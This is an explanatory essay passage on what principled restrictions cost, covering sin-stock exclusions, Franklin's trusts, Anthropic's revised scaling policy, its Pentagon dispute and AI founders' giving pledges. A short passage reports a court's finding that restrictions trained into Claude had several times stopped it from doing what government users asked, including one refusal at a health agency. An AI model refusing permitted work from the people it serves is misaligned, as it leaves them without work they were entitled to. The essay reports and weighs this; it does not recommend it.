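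Norway's figure might be low only because of the years it covers. *The Price of Sin* (2009), by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, tests the cost of exclusions over a much longer period. It compares American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, which many investors avoid on principle, with similar companies in other industries. Pension plans and other institutions that have to respect social norms owned less of these "sin stocks", and fewer analysts covered them. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks returned about 3 percentage points a year more than the comparable shares, after adjustment for some common sources of risk.

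One explanation is that shunned shares are cheap. Suppose a tobacco company pays $5 a share every year. At a price of $100, a shareholder earns 5% a year. If so many people refuse to own the shares that the price falls to $80, anyone who buys at that price earns 6.25%. Investors who refuse on principle leave this higher return to investors who will buy the shares, for as long as enough people keep refusing. Another possible reason, which Hong and Kacperczyk mention, is that these companies face a greater risk of lawsuits and investors want a higher return for bearing it.

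David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi disputed the first explanation in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017). Researchers split a portfolio's return into the part that any portfolio with the same general characteristics would have earned and a remainder, called alpha. Earlier studies had adjusted for characteristics such as a company's size and how cheap its shares were. Blitz and Fabozzi added high profitability and cautious investment in new assets, both of which have gone with higher returns in all kinds of industries. After this adjustment, sin stocks had no significant alpha. They had done well because the companies were profitable and expanded cautiously, not because people disapproved of them.

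If Blitz and Fabozzi are right, an investor can avoid tobacco at almost no cost by buying more shares in other companies with the same characteristics, such as soap or medicine companies. The prohibition would still exclude good investments, but equally good ones would remain. If Hong and Kacperczyk are right, no other shares can fully replace tobacco, because its extra return comes from the disapproval itself.

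Berle, Jorgensen and Odegaard (2024) found some support for the older view in companies that the Norwegian fund excluded and later readmitted. These companies' shares had an alpha of 5.6% a year during the exclusions, which fell to an insignificant level as soon as the exclusions ended. This fits the idea that exclusion makes shares cheap. But the fund readmits companies that have dropped the offending business or improved their conduct, so some of the good returns may have come from those changes. The comparison also leaves out companies that never reformed, which may have done worse.

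The disagreement makes little difference to the size of the loss. Tobacco would be about 0.6% of the Norwegian fund's shareholdings, so missing an extra return of 3% a year on it would cost the fund less than 0.02 percentage points a year. If all 171 excluded companies earned an extra 5.6% a year, the cost would be 0.16 points, and a 9-to-1 lead would still last about 1,400 years. A consultant hired by California's public pension fund, CalPERS, found that its tobacco ban had cost $3 billion between 2001 and 2014, about 1% of what the fund held in 2014. According to IPE, CalPERS decided to keep the ban anyway.

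The dispute matters more for an owner that wants to exclude half the economy. If sin stocks are merely profitable companies, the owner will run short of permitted companies with the same characteristics, and its purchases will raise their price. If sin stocks are cheap because people shun them, a very large owner will make them even cheaper by selling. The Norwegian fund owns on average about 1.5% of each company it invests in, so it can sell without giving its rivals much of a bargain, but an owner with 90% of the world's capital could not.

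### Why investors have it easy

The Norwegian fund holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries. When it sells its shares in a cigarette maker, it can buy others the same day. Few factory owners have so many substitutes. A company that refuses to burn coal needs another source of power where its factory is, and it may find only one or two.

Investors also give up only the profits from a forbidden product and can still use the product itself. Norway is buying frigates from the British company BAE Systems, although its fund is barred from owning BAE's shares. The ban costs the country a little money but does not weaken its defence. An owner that refused to build or use weapons would have a much bigger problem. Its loss would be defeat by an armed rival, which no fund's accounts could measure.

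Funds also don't fight each other for control. If a Danish pension fund outgrows Norway's, it gains no power over Norway's money, and courts protect both, so the 73 years in the table are hypothetical. A fund can withdraw its whole real return forever, fall ever further behind growth maximizers and still do everything its owner wants from it. If the largest owner could rob or outvote the others, withdrawing that much would lead to ruin.

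Finally, investors can choose prohibitions that cost them little. Norway's fund excludes coal companies at no measurable cost, but all the money the state pays into it comes from oil and gas. A rule against profiting from any fossil fuel would have left Norway without most of its fund. The government suspended the fund's conduct rules when it looked as if they might exclude technology companies, which could have been expensive. The exclusions with long track records are mostly those whose cost owners found acceptable, so on average they cost less than the principles people might want to keep.

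### Franklin's two hundred years

Norway's government spends from its fund every year, whereas Benjamin Franklin required two cities to let most of the money he left them grow for two centuries. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship, as Franklin had needed loans himself to set up in business.

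Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave £31,000 to grow for another century, to about £4 million. The first payout is a one-time loss. Without it, £1,000 at 5% would have grown to £17.3 million after two centuries, so spending three quarters of the fund halfway through would make the final sum about a quarter as large.

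The table compares Franklin's targets with the results that Walter Isaacson gives in the biography *Benjamin Franklin* (2003). The targets are in dollars at the exchange rate of Franklin's time.

| | Franklin's target | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $580,000 | About $400,000 | $172,000 |
| After 200 years | $18 million | Nearly $5 million | $2.3 million |

Both funds missed their targets, but they grew enormously from about $4,400 each. In the first century Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year and Philadelphia's by 3.7%. A difference of 0.9 points would be hard to notice in a single year's accounts, but by the end of that century Philadelphia's fund had only 43% as much as Boston's. In the second century the two grew at about the same rate, so Philadelphia's loss stopped compounding and its fund stayed at a little under half the size of Boston's, as it would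 after a one-time loss.

The living still got some benefit during the wait, because craftsmen could borrow the money. But Franklin's plan depended on an economy of apprentices and small workshops, which factories replaced within a few decades, and suitable borrowers became scarce. Boston's managers put much of the money with a life insurance company, and Philadelphia's fund eventually lent much of its money as home mortgages.

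The cities did spend the first payouts on projects Franklin would probably have liked. Boston founded a technical school, with a matching gift from the industrialist Andrew Carnegie, and Philadelphia built a science museum. In the 1990s, the final distribution in Boston led to a legal struggle that the state legislature had to settle, and the money went to the same school. Philadelphia used its share for scholarships in vocational training. After two centuries and many changes of trustees, people were still trying to work out what Franklin would have wanted.

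Franklin's trusts are encouraging for an owner that plans to postpone its welfare spending, but less encouraging than they look. Historians remember them partly because they survived, and a fair test would also count the bequests that trustees spent early, lost or diverted. The sums were also too small to be worth fighting over. An owner that set aside most of the world's wealth until 2226 would have to keep it from rivals who wanted it sooner, and from its own citizens, who would have good reasons to need it now.

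## Observed AI companies: restrictions on conduct and promises to give

AI companies have fewer ways around their own rules than a fund that avoids tobacco shares and can buy thousands of others instead. They also compete directly for customers, researchers and computer chips. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the best documented case because it has published its rules in detail and gone to court over some of them.

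In one week of February 2026, Anthropic relaxed one prohibition and kept another. On 24 February it withdrew a promise to stop training new models under certain conditions. The same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss two uses of Claude that the company would not allow. Two days later Amodei publicly refused to give way.

### The promise to pause

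Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of ability and it could not put adequate safeguards in place first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, set thresholds such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that passed this threshold needed stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide them at once, it would use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the danger was theft, delete it. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security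 was in place.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would then add little to the total danger. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So even in 2025, the promise did not fully cover the situation in which keeping it would put Anthropic at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

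Anthropic paid for the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025. It expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Anthropic (2026) later called the costs "reasonable", without giving a figure. A growth maximizer would also pay to stop rivals stealing its models, so part of that expense is not a cost of the company's principles.

#### How far behind a pause would leave a company

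A pause would have set a company back much more. The 2025 policy measures AI progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. By its estimate, effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. If a company paused for six months while its rivals kept up that pace, they would pull ahead by a factor of √35, or about 6. If everyone then grew at the same rate, the company would stay six months behind and the ratio would stay at about 6, so a single pause would be a one-time loss.

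The loss would be larger if AI began to speed up AI research. The policy's highest research threshold is a model that would raise the pace to about 1,000-fold a year, and six months at that pace amounts to a factor of about 32. A pause would therefore set a company back most when the policy was most likely to require one. A company that had to pause again at each new threshold would fall further behind each time.

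### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises instead to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

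Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The table describes the February version, which Anthropic had revised three times by the end of May. A "highly capable" model here is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
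| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and careless | No specific promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic can lose its lead by delaying, but the delay is not meant to put it behind. In the second, Anthropic only has to do what its rivals have already done. Unlike the old rule, which could have made the company lose the race, the new promises to delay apply mainly where a delay would not have that effect.

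#### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main argument is that a pause by one developer might increase the total risk from all developers. If the others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful would determine how fast AI development moved, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

This is the reasoning of someone with a goal, like the person in Nozick's example who wants to minimize murders, not of someone under a side constraint. The original policy limited the risk that Anthropic itself could create. The new one lets Anthropic create more risk than it thinks the industry should accept, if stopping would leave the world worse off. The argument may well be correct, but a company can always find reasons to think that its own success is good for everyone, and accepting the argument removes the protection that a constraint gives against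 such self-serving predictions.

Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that concluded that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. If so, Anthropic could not have both kept the rule and continued training, however much it spent.

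The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected a loss, as Norway did when it suspended its fund's exclusions.

#### Whether the rule spread

Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy, which would have made keeping it less of a competitive disadvantage. This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California and New York later passed laws requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. Those laws close some of the gap between careful and careless companies, because all large developers have to write and publish a plan. As Anthropic describes them, though, the laws cover assessing and disclosing risks, so they do little to help a company that pauses alone.

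### The critics

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. If this is right, Anthropic's prediction is partly self-fulfilling. A rival that had been considering a pause now knows that Anthropic has not promised to pause unless others do.

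Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make only efforts that do not interfere much with its business. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and the board could change it, but other people can't rely much on a promise that a company may revise before keeping it becomes burdensome.

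It is hard to tell from Anthropic's conduct whether safety concerns or business interests explain the change. A developer would keep competing if it believed its rivals would be more dangerous, or if it only wanted to win. The two motives would lead to different conduct if Anthropic had a clear lead but had not contained the risk, because the 2026 policy would then require it to wait.

### Two uses of Claude

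Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested a different prohibition. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. That autumn the department asked it to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

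Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. A better model could remove the first objection, and new laws might remove the second. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The limits may not have been absolute, since Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had been willing to consider exceptions if the department called them at the time.

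#### From a lost contract to a blacklist

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that many of the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and set a deadline of 27 February. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on civilian work. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies cut off access within days.

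Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safety measures as "safety theater". It is unclear how much of OpenAI's new work would otherwise have gone to Anthropic, but the department evidently found another supplier quickly. Such suppliers had become easier to find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

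The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The blacklist threatened far more, because it also reached Anthropic's private customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts, and Anthropic presented evidence that cancellations could total hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If the true figure were $2 billion, the blacklist would cost Anthropic ten times as much as losing the whole agreement. But these were Anthropic's own estimates of possible losses, made in an urgent court motion. The judges who rejected that motion in April described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported.

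The return gap leaves out the loss an owner suffers when a powerful customer punishes it for having a rule. The size of that loss depends partly on what the courts allow.

#### Two courts

By the end of November 2026 two courts had reached opposite conclusions about measures that rested on different laws.

| Government measure | Effect | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Ruled unlawful in August |
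| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors may not do any business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excludes Anthropic from the department's supply chain | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

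The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. On that view, a company with a prohibition has to accept losing customers who dislike the prohibition, but the government may not drive away its other customers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

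In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the remaining designation. They found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its opinions. They also noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The department could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

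The California court saw less reason for doubt. One of those refusals came from the ordinary commercial version, used by a health agency, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or change a model once the department had it. But the appeal judges' worry would apply to any owner whose AI systems have principles of their own. A customer may pay less for a system that might refuse an order, even if it never does.

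On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably do so, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

#### What the refusal cost

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology after Hegseth signed the designation. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. After the August ruling, TechSpot reported that other federal agencies were still using the company's products.

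This suggests that the refusal has done less damage than the blacklist threatened, but it may still have cost Anthropic revenue. Suppose Anthropic's revenue tripled in the year after the dispute. Without the restrictions it might have grown 3.2-fold, in which case the refusal cost the company about 6% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. Or it might have grown only 2.8-fold without them, if the refusal won the trust of other customers. Nobody can observe the same company without its restrictions, so revenue growth alone cannot show which is true.

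Anthropic's position was also unusually strong. Hegseth told its representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and a customer that badly needs a product will tolerate more from its supplier. A company whose rivals had equally good systems could not count on the same tolerance.

Anthropic may have kept its military restrictions and weakened its rule on pausing training because the two threatened different parts of the business. The military restrictions put some customers at risk but did not slow research, while a pause would have stopped the training that all the company's products depend on. This would fit a company that gives up a principle when it threatens growth itself. But two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the people involved may simply have thought one rule was wiser than the other.

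### Promises to give

The founders of AI companies have also promised to spend large sums on other people. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match the employees' donations. The essay gave no deadline for the founders' donations and no total for what they had given so far.

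The founders will give from their own shares, so their giving need not reduce what Anthropic can invest. A founder with shares worth $5 billion could give $4 billion of them to a charity, and the company would have as many chips and researchers as before. The gift would reduce the founder's own fortune by four fifths, a large but one-time loss.

Matching donations is different because the company itself has to pay. Paying in cash would leave it less to reinvest. It could keep its cash by issuing new shares instead, but every existing shareholder would then own slightly less of the company.

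#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is responsible for the company's charitable promises. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it announced that the foundation owned about 26% of the business, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI, but set no deadline. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, so part of its endowment depends on the company's future growth.

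In December 2025, only weeks after the reorganization, the foundation announced its first grants, which gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits. This was about 0.03% of the value of its stake. Later grants may be much larger.

The cost of the $25 billion depends heavily on when the foundation pays it. Paying it all at once would take 19% of the stake. Paying $1 billion a year for 25 years would have a present value of about $14 billion at a 5% return, or 11% of the stake. If OpenAI's shares rise faster than 5% a year, waiting would cost the foundation even less, but it would delay help for people who need medical treatment now.

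Like Anthropic's founders, the foundation can raise money by selling shares to other investors, without taking anything out of the company. But OpenAI also sells new shares to pay for its expansion. If the foundation sold many shares at the same time, the two would compete for the same investors, and OpenAI might have to accept a lower price.

#### When giving depends on winning

Holding the money in shares until it is given away also ties the charity to the company's success. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion, about 32 times the grants it made in December 2025. Anthropic's founders have promised four fifths of their wealth to charity, so charity would bear four fifths of any loss they took from a pause or a lost contract. A founder who wants to help people therefore has a charitable reason, as well as a selfish one, to relax any prohibition that slows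 the company down.
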